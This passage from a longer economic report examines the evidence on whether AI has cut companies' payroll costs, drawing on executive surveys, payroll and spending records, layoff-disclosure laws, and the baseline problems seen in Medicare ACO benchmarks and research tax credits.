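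Reducing costs was not a leading motive either. Executives rated nine reasons for investing in AI from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). More efficient production scored 2.9 and higher labour productivity 2.7, but lower labour costs scored 2.0 and lower other costs 1.8. Some executives may not admit to wanting a smaller payroll, and a company that wants higher productivity may later use it to hire fewer people. Implied gains were larger at companies that wanted to improve their products or reach more customers, but not significantly larger at those that cared most about labour costs.

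Among companies that invested in AI in 2025, those that spent more did not have significantly larger gains that year on either measure, so an auditor could not use a company's AI budget to estimate its benefit.

Large companies are the most likely to have payroll savings. Those with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7 percent in 2026, or 70 jobs at a company of 10,000. When weighted to represent the whole US economy, the survey answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 78,000 to 925,000.

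### Nine in ten executives see no effect yet

A larger survey gives an even smaller estimate of the gains so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. Although 69 percent of their companies used AI, 89 percent of the executives said it had not affected productivity, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. The average productivity gain over the three years was 0.29 percent.

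In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, only 9 percent of US executives reported any effect on productivity. In the Baslandze survey, conducted at about the same time, at least a quarter of finance chiefs reported a gain of 1 percent or more in a single year. The surveys covered different companies, but their wording probably also contributed to the gap. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, which makes it harder to count benefits that don't show up in sales.

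The 0.29 percent figure is less precise than it looks because executives chose ranges. An effect of up to 5 percent was counted as 2.5 percent, and a larger one as 7.5 percent. If the 11 percent who reported an effect had all chosen the smaller gain, the average would be 0.28 percent, but if their true gain was 1 percent instead of 2.5, it would be 0.11 percent. A levy on the average gain would therefore depend on the values assigned to the ranges, although the finding that most executives saw no effect does not.

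The same executives expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 percent and reducing employment by 0.7 percent. British executives expect about two-thirds of their reduction in employment to come from hiring fewer people. Most of that saving would be the pay of people who were never hired, so an auditor could not find it by looking for departures. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

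Both surveys ended in January 2026, so their figures for past gains exclude any from AI models released later that year. The figures are better evidence that savings were rare up to 2025 than that savings are rare now.

### What payroll records can rule out

Payroll records don't rely on executives' estimates, which can be optimistic. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied AI chatbots using Danish administrative data on work and pay. According to Yotzov and colleagues, the estimated effects on earnings and employment were close to zero as of 2024, for both workers and workplaces.

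This is good evidence against large payroll savings from early chatbots in Denmark. The chatbots may still have saved time, because freeing up workers' time, as Copilot did for the British officials, doesn't change pay or headcount. The registers also wouldn't show a saving like Klarna's, which was on a foreign contractor.

### Freelancers and AI subscriptions

Payments to suppliers can show some of what payrolls leave out. Ramp, an American company, provides software and cards that businesses use to pay their bills, so it can see what its customers pay to AI suppliers and to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork. Stevens (2026), who works for Ramp, used these records in *Payrolls to Prompts* to examine how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work.

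The study covers firms that paid for freelancers in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of them paid for none. Stevens then compared firms by the share of their spending that had gone to freelancers. At the firms where that share had been highest, it fell by 15 percentage points relative to the firms where it had been lowest, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose by 0.8 points.

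Stevens concludes that these firms replaced each dollar of freelance work with 3 cents of AI, although dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents. The figure was 30 cents in the group that relied somewhat less on freelancers, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. The apparent saving on a dollar of freelance work is therefore between 70 and 97 cents.

Unlike hours saved, this is money that firms stopped paying to freelancers, if the comparison is right. But Stevens selected the firms in a way that makes a fall in spending likely even without AI. Firms that were spending unusually heavily on freelancers in early 2022 would tend to spend less later, since a firm that hired them to build a website then, for example, may not need another in 2025. The data show some sign of this. The firms that relied on freelancers most had spent significantly more on them in late 2021, so their spending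 was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. Stevens acknowledges this problem but notes that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

Using shares of spending can also make a firm's growth look like replacement by AI. A start-up might spend $50,000 a quarter in 2022, including $10,000 on freelancers, and $200,000 a quarter by 2025, including the same $10,000 on freelancers and $1,600 on AI. The freelancers' share falls 15 points, from 20 to 5 percent, while the AI share rises 0.8 points. The calculation would treat AI as having replaced most of the freelance work, although the firm still spends as much on freelancers as before. Comparing it with firms that barely used freelancers doesn't correct this, because their share had almost no room to fall. Growth can't explain the whole decline in the freelancers' share, though, because total spending on freelancers across Ramp's customers did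 shrink from 2024.

The figure of 3 cents also leaves out part of the cost. Stevens could not count AI from Google or Microsoft, the computers that some firms rent to run models, or the engineers who maintain them. The figure also omits the time people spend writing instructions and checking results. If a firm hired a permanent employee to do what its freelancers used to do, the salary could cancel the saving. An auditor calculating what one firm saved would need its project list as well as its invoices, to see whether the firm still needed the work its freelancers had done.

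### Companies that talk about AI

Listed companies discuss their business with investors in quarterly earnings calls. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, had a language model search more than 340,000 transcripts for evidence that a company was using AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it reported such use in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had been similar in size, growth and profitability before the adoption but never became adopters.

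The effects differed before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022:

| Adopters compared with matched companies | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth, points a year | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue growth, points a year | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Growth in revenue per employee, points a year | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |
| Profit margin, points | −0.4 (not significant) | +2.2 (borderline) |

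Rice and Guerrini interpret the early losses as the start of a productivity J-curve and the later figures as a sign that AI has begun to replace labour. The slower growth in employment is the most reliable of the later results. It means about 70 fewer jobs a year at a company with 10,000 employees, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to about 130. The gain in revenue per employee is less reliable because about half of it comes from a rise in revenue that may be due to chance.

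Profit margin is the closest of these measures to a saving because it reflects the AI fees that a company records as expenses, which revenue per employee does not. But the margin result fails the check for parallel trends. Adopters' margins were already moving differently from those of the matched companies before adoption, so the 2.2 points may have nothing to do with AI.

A company that talks about AI also doesn't necessarily use it. The language model agreed with human readers on 87 percent of a test sample, but even a perfect reading would show only what executives chose to mention. Rice and Guerrini warn that some companies may have been planning a restructuring when they began to talk about AI. A chief executive who is about to stop hiring has a reason to describe the company as a leader in automation. The matching can't remove this bias, because plans don't appear in the accounts used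 for matching.

### Comparing firms by their exposure to AI

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI's staff and paid contractors, found that the American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than those that did not. Non-buyers may have used a rival's AI, so they are not a clean comparison group. Adoption is also gradual. Among organisations that had adopted by June 2025, the amount of text ChatGPT produced grew roughly fourfold by March 2026.

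One way around these problems is to ignore who adopted AI and compare firms by how much of their work AI could do. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, describes such a design for Canadian firms. It gives each firm an exposure score based on the jobs it had in 2019–2021:

Exposure = sum over occupations of (share of payroll × AI score of the occupation)

The AI score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help with, where tasks that need additional software count half. The payroll shares predate ChatGPT, so a firm can't have chosen them in response to it. The design, a form of difference-in-differences, compares how productivity changed after 2022 at more and less exposed firms in the same industry.

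| Invented example | More exposed retailers | Less exposed retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll share of support agents (AI score 0.8) | 60% | 20% |
| Payroll share of drivers (AI score 0.1) | 40% | 80% |
| Exposure | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Change in productivity | +6% | +4% |

If productivity in both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, AI raised it by 2 percentage points more at the more exposed retailers. The total gain is unknown because every firm has some exposure, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. AI may have added 2 percent at the more exposed retailers and nothing at the others, or 5 percent and 3 percent.

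The 2 points are also an average over all exposed retailers, including those that never used AI. Suppose half of the more exposed retailers adopted it, compared with 30 percent of the less exposed. If exposure affects productivity only through adoption, the firms that adopted because of their higher exposure gained 10 percent on average (2 points divided by the 0.2 difference in adoption rates). Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any error in the 2 points by five. The estimate for American factories was fragile for the same reason, though the problem was worse there. And if the more exposed retailers took customers from the less exposed, one group's gain and the other's loss would both widen the gap between them, even though retailers as a whole had gained nothing.

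Surveys and records of many firms don't show what any single firm saved. Suppose productivity at individual retailers typically moves 20 points above or below the average change, because of new competitors, lost contracts or a change of management. Across 10,000 retailers in each group, these differences mostly cancel out, and the standard error of the gap between the groups' averages is about 0.3 points. At a single retailer, a 2-point gain from AI can't be distinguished from these 20-point swings. A government that charged every exposed retailer for the average gain would collect from some that had lost money on AI and undercharge those that had benefited most.

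Agyekum has so far tested the method only on synthetic data with a known effect built in, so the method has produced no estimate for real firms. In these tests, with only about 40 industries, a common check for parallel trends raised false alarms far too often, which could lead researchers to reject a sound comparison.

### "Zero financial payoff"

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, claimed in his *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slok compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven but stayed flat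 at the rest. Fortune (2026), citing an earlier note by Slok, reported that margins rose from about 15 to 25 percent at the seven between early 2023 and early 2026 and stayed near 10 percent at the others.

Four of the seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia) sell AI, chips or computing power to other companies, so the group's rising margins are weak evidence of what AI saves its users. The other 493 include technology companies such as IBM, so the split does not cleanly separate technology companies from the rest.

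Flat margins count against very large savings. Suppose companies have a 10 percent margin and spend 30 percent of revenue on pay. If AI had cut payrolls by a tenth, net of all costs, margins would have risen to 13 percent. Competition might have forced companies to pass the saving on to customers, but revenue per worker would still have risen by about 8 percent, because revenue would have fallen by only 3 percent while the number of workers fell by a tenth. Slok's figures show no such rise. The figures are still compatible with savings on contractors that companies passed on to customers, since contractors don't count as employees.

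However, small savings could easily exist without being visible in margins. A payroll saving of 1 percent would raise the margin from 10 to 10.3 percent, and a change in interest rates or fuel prices could hide that. Slok's comparison also doesn't show what margins would have been without AI, and they might have fallen. Slok had been more cautious in February, when he wrote that a J-curve might explain the missing gains but added "Maybe not", according to Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data, suggesting it will enhance labor*.

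Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to raise productivity and profits eventually. According to Lichtenberg, he also reports that among American industries outside manufacturing, employment has grown more slowly in those where more firms use AI. That pattern would appear if AI saved labour, but also if struggling industries turned to AI to cut costs.

The best objection to Slok is that an average over 493 companies mixes heavy users of AI with companies that hardly use it. In Rice and Guerrini's data, about 43 percent of American companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If each adopter gained 1.6 points a year in revenue per employee and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by only 0.7 points a year, which is easy to miss. The comparison of adopters with matched companies can detect such a difference, and its results since ChatGPT's release lean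 towards a gain for adopters.

That reply is still weak on the point Slok cares about most, because the gain in revenue per employee is only borderline and the higher margins may predate adoption. When Rice and Guerrini leave out American technology companies and average over all years, employment still grows about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies, but revenue per employee is almost the same. These data don't justify saying "zero", but nobody has yet shown a clear rise in profits outside the technology sector either.

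## Layoff reports that name AI as the cause

The executives in these surveys answered voluntarily, and readers can't tell which company gave which answer. New York State instead asks named employers whether technology contributed to their layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice that employers must file before a mass layoff has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reports that no company ticked it in the first year.

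Some companies have been much more open in public. Salesforce cut 4,000 employees in September 2025 and said AI had made them unnecessary, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* Block, Snap and Atlassian tied large layoffs to AI in 2026, the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). If any of these four companies filed a notice in New York by May, it did not check the box.

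### Who has to file, and what the box means

Firms that replaced staff with AI may not have had to file a layoff notice in New York. The state's rules apply to companies with at least 50 employees, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). A mass layoff must affect at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's workforce, according to Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). A site with 600 employees could therefore lay off 150 without meeting either test. A nurses' union says that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). That is also too few to count as a mass layoff.

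Employers that have to file may not know what the box means. It is for layoffs to which technology "contributed," according to National Law Review; for job losses "related" to technology, according to Gutstein and Uddin; and for cuts "due to" technology, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. An employer with several reasons for a layoff could honestly answer yes under one wording and no under another. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review points out that legislators never amended the law to include it, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer.

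Zero out of 160 could plausibly occur even with honest answers if replacement was rare. If one layoff in a hundred involved AI, the chance of finding none among 160 companies would be about one in five. If one in twenty did, the chance would be less than one in 3,000. The empty boxes are therefore strong evidence that either few of these layoffs involved AI or some employers did not disclose it, but they can't show which.

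### The Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month. It attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is 21 percent of the 692,510 cuts from all causes reported in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The firm relies on the reasons employers give in their announcements and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

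This total differs from New York's zero partly because the two figures measure different things. Challenger covers the whole country, and New York accounted for only 7 percent of the cuts announced in November 2026. Challenger also counts jobs, so a few large employers can dominate its total. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October.

Challenger also counts planned layoffs, while New York employers file a notice only 90 days before a layoff. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Many of those cuts may not appear in any state's layoff notices for years, and some may never appear because the workers retire.

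### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

A chief executive who credits AI for a layoff sounds more in control than one who admits to hiring too many people or losing customers. Investors may also expect further savings. A vague claim carries little legal risk, although regulators can punish companies for making false claims to investors, as they did with Presto.

Making the same claim on a state form brings a company little benefit and some risk. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* says that admitting to having replaced people with AI can damage a company's reputation. A union could also quote the admission, and it could cost the company money if lawmakers later restrict or tax such layoffs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) concludes that companies have reasons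 both to overstate and to understate AI's role, so their own figures shouldn't be taken at face value.

The evidence that companies blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons is circumstantial. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that some supposed AI layoffs appear to be meant to undo over-hiring during the pandemic or free up cash for AI investment. It cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a "silver bullet excuse". But both men have a stake in AI companies and may not want the public to blame AI for lost jobs.

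Layoffs made to free up cash for AI are particularly confusing. If a company lays off 100 people to pay for a data centre, it has cut the jobs because of AI in one sense, but no AI does their work. The money it saves on payroll goes to the data centre.

The Challenger figures are also consistent with some relabelling, where employers that used to blame the economy for job cuts now blame AI. From the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts attributed to everything else fell from 1.12 million to 0.55 million. A 92 percent drop in government job cuts accounts for roughly half of that fall. Relabelling could explain some of the rest, but the totals would look the same if AI had replaced more people while business conditions improved.

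National unemployment figures can't settle this. SIEPR researchers find that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. That counts against mass replacement. But a fifth of the American labour force is about 34 million people, so even if all 142,393 cuts had fallen on the most exposed group and nobody had found a new job, that group's unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.4 points.

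### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Layoff reports also miss people a company never hires. SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI's effects are more visible in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. A company that shrank its call-centre team from 100 people to 87 by leaving vacancies unfilled would not file a notice in New York and might never announce anything for Challenger to count.

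Young workers appear to be the most affected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to others, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In August 2026 they put the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds at 19 percent. AI may not explain all of it, because hiring in these occupations weakened in 2022, when interest rates were rising and AI could do much less. When they controlled for other causes, the decline became notable only in 2024. AI was a more plausible explanation by then, but nobody can tell which vacancies disappeared because of it.

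### The reporting bills

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would count some of these missing hires. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require public companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired and retrained, and how many vacated positions they left unfilled. The Labor Department would decide which private companies to include and would publish the results.

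Each number covers only changes "substantially due to" AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. A layoff counts only if AI replaced or automated the person's work, which would rule out cuts made just to pay for a data centre. An unfilled position counts only if someone held it during the previous quarter. The call-centre team would report its 13 vacancies, but a team that handled 10 percent more queries without adding people would report nothing. Klarna wouldn't report the agents its bot replaced, because they worked for contractors.

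California has gone further with SB 951, a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Legislators changed its definition of an AI layoff several times. An early draft covered positions eliminated "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June the test was "caused in whole" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The final version covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by such technology (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Employers must list the job functions they will automate. Legislators dropped a requirement in earlier drafts that companies give notice when they stopped hiring because of AI.

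| | Required link to technology | Are unfilled jobs counted? | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York checkbox | Unclear | No | Unclear | In use since March 2025 |
| California SB 951 | "In whole or in substantial part" | No | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| Proposed New York displacement act | "In whole or in substantial part" | No | Up to $10,000 a day if wilful, plus back pay and lost state aid | Introduced in 2026 |
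| Federal Clarity Act | "Substantially due to" | Only recently vacated ones | None specified | In Senate committee |

A House version of the Clarity Act followed in June 2026. Connecticut's law took effect in October and requires employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. New York's legislature has passed a bill requiring annual reports on AI's effects from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

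Under the proposed New York displacement act, an employer that declared an AI layoff would have to offer the affected staff 90 days of continued work, the equivalent wages, or a retraining programme. It could avoid this expense by deciding that AI was only a minor cause, and an inspector would need the baseline to prove otherwise.

### One layoff and three counts

Suppose a company has 240 people processing invoices for other businesses. It loses a client that supplied a sixth of the work, so it needs only 200. It then buys an AI tool that cuts the staff time per invoice by a fifth, which reduces the number of people it needs to 160. It moves an eighth of the remaining work to an office abroad, which leaves work for 140, and lays off the other 100 people all at once.

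Without the AI tool, the company would still have lost the client and moved an eighth of the work abroad, leaving it with 175 people. The tool made 40 posts unnecessary, but five of those would have gone abroad anyway, so it accounts for 35 of the lost posts.

| Rule | AI layoffs |
|---|---|
| Count the layoff only if AI was its sole cause | 0 |
| Count the posts that would have survived without the AI tool | 35 |
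| Count the whole layoff if AI was a substantial cause | 100 |

Under California's June draft, the first answer would have been correct. Under the law as signed, the third probably would be, since AI accounts for more than a third of the cuts. If "primarily" in the early draft means more than half, the answer would again be zero. The company could tell investors that AI played a substantial part in cutting 100 posts and leave a box for layoffs caused entirely by AI empty, and both disclosures would be truthful.

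Under the Clarity Act, the company would have to count the individuals whose work AI had taken over. But all 100 people did the same job, so nobody can say which 35 of them the tool replaced, and the company could defend almost any number.

The figure of 35 is the only one of the three that helps to calculate a saving, because it is the difference between the company's actual staff of 140 and the 175 it would otherwise need. The company would still have to subtract the tool's fees and the other costs of the change. Even this figure depends on what counts as AI's effect. The company may never learn why the client left, but if the client now processes invoices with its own AI, the company would still have 210 people without AI, and AI would account for all 70 lost posts.

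### Whether a poor count is better than none

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six federal bills on AI and work, including the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and warns that overreacting to fears of job losses could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025) is more critical, predicting "inconsistent, low-value data", partly because AI often takes over some of a person's tasks without eliminating the job.

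The bill's sponsors reply that Congress knows too little to act. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who co-leads the House version, said that nobody knows "when, how or to what extent" AI will change work, and that lawmakers need timely data to respond, according to Giella. Anders Humlum, who co-wrote the Danish payroll study, told Chicago Policy Review that employers' answers are biased because AI is on everyone's mind, but could serve as an "initial flag" that layoffs are happening before research could show it. He also suggests requiring AI companies to disclose how much each industry uses their products, since they already collect that information.

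Humlum's argument works best if the bias stays constant. If companies always admitted to half of their AI layoffs, a doubling in the reports would still mean that AI layoffs had doubled. But companies would probably admit to fewer if doing so meant paying 90 days of wages, so reported AI layoffs could fall even as the actual number rose.

California's list of job functions may be more useful than its test of cause. If the invoice company declares that software will match invoices to orders, an inspector can check a year later whether it does. The inspector still wouldn't know how many of the 100 jobs the software replaced, but could catch a company that had credited AI with work people were still doing.

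## Incentives already paid against an estimated baseline

What an employer says in a layoff report rarely changes what it owes or receives. In other areas, however, the US government makes payments based on an estimate of what someone would otherwise have spent. Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people, rewards groups of doctors and hospitals whose patients cost less than a benchmark, and US tax law has long rewarded companies for research spending above a base amount. Both schemes have run long enough to show how people behave when their income depends on a baseline.

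### How Medicare sets a benchmark

An accountable care organisation (ACO) is a group of doctors, hospitals or other providers that takes responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a set of patients. Medicare pays each bill as usual. At the end of the year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, compares the total with the ACO's spending benchmark. Under the Medicare Shared Savings Program, an ACO that spends less than its benchmark and meets quality standards receives a share of the difference. The share was 40 to 75 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2024). At the start of 2026 the programme had 511 ACOs with 12.6 million patients, and 76 percent of the ACOs had agreed to repay part of any overspending, according to CMS's *2026 Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026).

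The federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, set out the calculation for agreements that began in 2024 or later:

1. CMS takes what Medicare spent in the previous three years on the patients it would have assigned to the ACO. It cuts off each patient's costs at the national 99th percentile, so that a few catastrophic illnesses don't distort the average.
2. It adjusts for how sick the patients were and brings the first two years up to the level of the third, using national and regional growth in spending. In a first agreement, the three years count for 10, 30 and 60 percent.
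3. It can then raise the benchmark because the ACO spends less than its region, because it saved money in the past, or because it serves many poor patients. An ACO that qualifies on several grounds gets only the largest increase.
4. Each year it updates the benchmark. Two-thirds of the update follows actual growth in spending, and one-third follows a forecast fixed at the start of the agreement.
5. When a new agreement begins, normally after five years, it resets the benchmark from the latest three years, weighted equally.

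Suppose an ACO's patients cost $800 less than the regional average. The first time CMS makes the regional adjustment, it adds 35 percent of that gap to the ACO's benchmark. If spending then grows by 3 percent against a forecast of 6 percent, the benchmark rises by 4 percent.

| Invented example | Per patient |
|---|---|
| Weighted past spending | $11,720 |
| Regional adjustment | +$280 |
| Update of 4 percent | +$480 |
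| Benchmark for the first year | $12,480 |
| Spending if the ACO changes nothing | $12,072 |

An ACO with 10,000 patients would come in $4.1 million under its benchmark without changing anyone's care, and at a 50 percent share it would receive about $2 million. Benchmarks are generous partly by design, because they have to be attractive enough for doctors to join. The Congressional Budget Office stresses that they are not estimates of what spending would have been without the programme.

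### Two measures of the same savings

*Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the programme saved $7.4 billion against the benchmarks in 2025, of which Medicare kept $2.5 billion. In 2024, three-quarters of ACOs earned payments, totalling $4.1 billion. *Medicare ACOs saved $2.4B in 2024, setting a new record* (Fierce Healthcare, 2025) puts that year's saving at $643 per patient before those payments and $241 after them.

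Independent researchers instead compare ACO patients with similar patients whose doctors did not join. The Congressional Budget Office gives these studies much more weight, and concludes that they generally find small net savings. For 214 ACOs in other, temporary Medicare programmes, difference-in-differences estimates put the reduction in spending at $2.8 billion, of which $317 million was left after the payments to ACOs.

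But a benchmark can also show a loss where comparison groups show a saving. *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) used comparison groups and estimated that ACOs run by physician groups saved Medicare $256 million in 2015 after bonuses. At ACOs that included hospitals, bonuses offset the savings. Measured against its benchmarks, the whole programme lost Medicare about $216 million that year.

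A small error can cause such a reversal. If we assume a round cost of $12,000 for each of the 11.2 million patients in the programme at the start of 2025, Medicare spent about $134 billion on them. Benchmarks that were 1.9 percent too high on average would account for the entire $2.5 billion.

Comparison groups have problems too. Doctors who learn to avoid unnecessary scans may order fewer for all their patients, including some in the comparison group, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. And as more doctors join, researchers find it harder to assemble a suitable comparison group from those who haven't.

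### Choosing when to join and whom to count

Participation is voluntary, so a group of doctors can estimate its benchmark first and join only if it expects a payment. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups with 10,000 patients each, none would change its care after joining. Half of the groups cost 2 percent less than their benchmarks for reasons the formula does not account for, and half cost 2 percent more. If only the cheaper half joins, and each benchmark is $12,480 per patient per year, the programme reports savings of about $125 million a year even though spending has not changed.

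This kind of selection seems to have happened. CMS began blending regional spending into benchmarks in 2017, which favours groups whose spending is already low, and one study reviewed by the Congressional Budget Office found that new entrants then tended to have lower past spending. When CMS later made ACOs accept the risk of losses sooner, for the first time since the programme began more ACOs left than joined. *Promise vs. Practice* (2021) notes that recent assessments found minimal net savings in 2019, even though the ACOs that failed to save had dropped out more often. Researchers still dispute how much selection inflates the estimates. Three studies tried to correct for it, and the correction noticeably changed the estimated savings in two of them.

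An ACO can also change which patients it is responsible for. CMS identifies a medical practice, which may contain many doctors, by its tax number. Suppose a practice has ten doctors with 500 patients each. Nine have patients who cost an average of $10,000 a year, and the tenth has patients who cost $20,000, so the past average is $11,000. If the tenth doctor starts billing under another tax number, the average falls to $10,000, and the other nine appear to have saved $4.5 million. Adjusting for illness would remove some of this apparent saving, depending on how well it predicts the difference in cost. *Challenges in maintaining and increasing savings from accountable care organizations*, from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommends using the same clinicians, identified by their individual numbers, for both the baseline and the year under review. The tenth doctor's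 patients would then drop out of both.

The adjustment for illness can inflate the benchmark because it relies on the diagnoses that doctors record. When a doctor records a patient's mild kidney disease for the first time, the patient looks sicker and the benchmark rises. The new record is often more accurate, but the patient costs no more than before. CMS therefore limits the growth of an ACO's risk score to 3 percentage points more than changes in age and similar characteristics would explain. On the benchmark above, 3 percent is still $374 per patient, almost as much as the $408 that the ACO "saved" by doing nothing.

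### The penalty for past success

Resetting the benchmark keeps it up to date, but it also means that an ACO's savings lower its later benchmarks. Suppose an ACO saves an extra $1 per patient in one of the three years before a reset and keeps a 50 percent share, or 50 cents. That year makes up a third of the next benchmark, which falls by 33 cents for five years. The ACO therefore loses 17 cents a year, or 83 cents in total, which is more than the 50 cents it earned.

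The Congressional Budget Office calls this the ratchet effect and says it greatly weakens the incentive to cut spending. Under the newer rules, CMS can add back half of an ACO's average past savings, up to a cap. In the example, that reduces the later loss to 42 cents and leaves the ACO 8 cents ahead. Basing more of the benchmark on regional spending also weakens the ratchet effect, but it attracts groups whose spending was already low. CMS is still adjusting this balance, and its *Shared Savings Program* lists another set of changes from November 2026.

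### Tax credits for extra research

A government that subsidises all research pays for a lot of work that companies would have done anyway. An incremental credit is meant to avoid this by applying only to spending above a base. When Congress created the American research credit in 1981, it set the rate at 25 percent and the base at the company's average research spending over the previous three years.

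That base has the same defect as the Medicare reset. A company that spends an extra $1 on research earns 25 cents of credit now, but the spending raises its base by 33 cents in each of the next three years, which reduces its credit by 8.3 cents each year. These reductions cancel out the original 25 cents, so the company gains only the use of the money in the meantime, which is worth 4.3 cents at a 10 percent interest rate.

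Congress later changed the base. Since 1990, the base for the regular credit has been a company's mid-1980s ratio of research spending to sales, multiplied by its recent sales, with special rules for younger companies. A simplified alternative, added in the 2000s, uses half of a company's average research spending over the previous three years.

| Base | Credit on an extra $1 | Later credit lost, at 10 percent interest | Net incentive |
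|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the previous three years (1981) | 25.0 cents | 20.7 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Fixed ratio to sales (from 1990) | 20.0 cents | 0 | 20.0 cents |
| Half the three-year average (simplified) | 14.0 cents | 5.8 cents | 8.2 cents |

These figures ignore limits that reduce some companies' credits. The fixed ratio gives by far the strongest incentive, because a company can't raise its base by doing more research. But a ratio from the mid-1980s is a poor estimate of what the same company would spend on research today. A company may therefore collect a large credit for research it already planned to do, or get nothing for increasing its research because its old ratio was unusually high.

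### Ordinary costs relabelled as research

Companies can also respond by changing what they call research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for qualifying high-technology firms. After a 2008 reform, large firms had to spend at least 3 percent of sales on research to qualify, and smaller firms 4 or 6 percent. A large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and research at 2.9 percent of sales could save 3 million yuan in tax by reporting another 300,000 yuan of research.

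Tax records showed many firms just above each threshold and unusually few just below. Some of those above had probably done more research. But Chinese accounts include research within administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the same thresholds, as they would if firms had reported ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that relabelled costs made up 24 percent of reported research. That share depends on the model, but the drop at the thresholds is visible in the raw records and hard to explain without relabelling.

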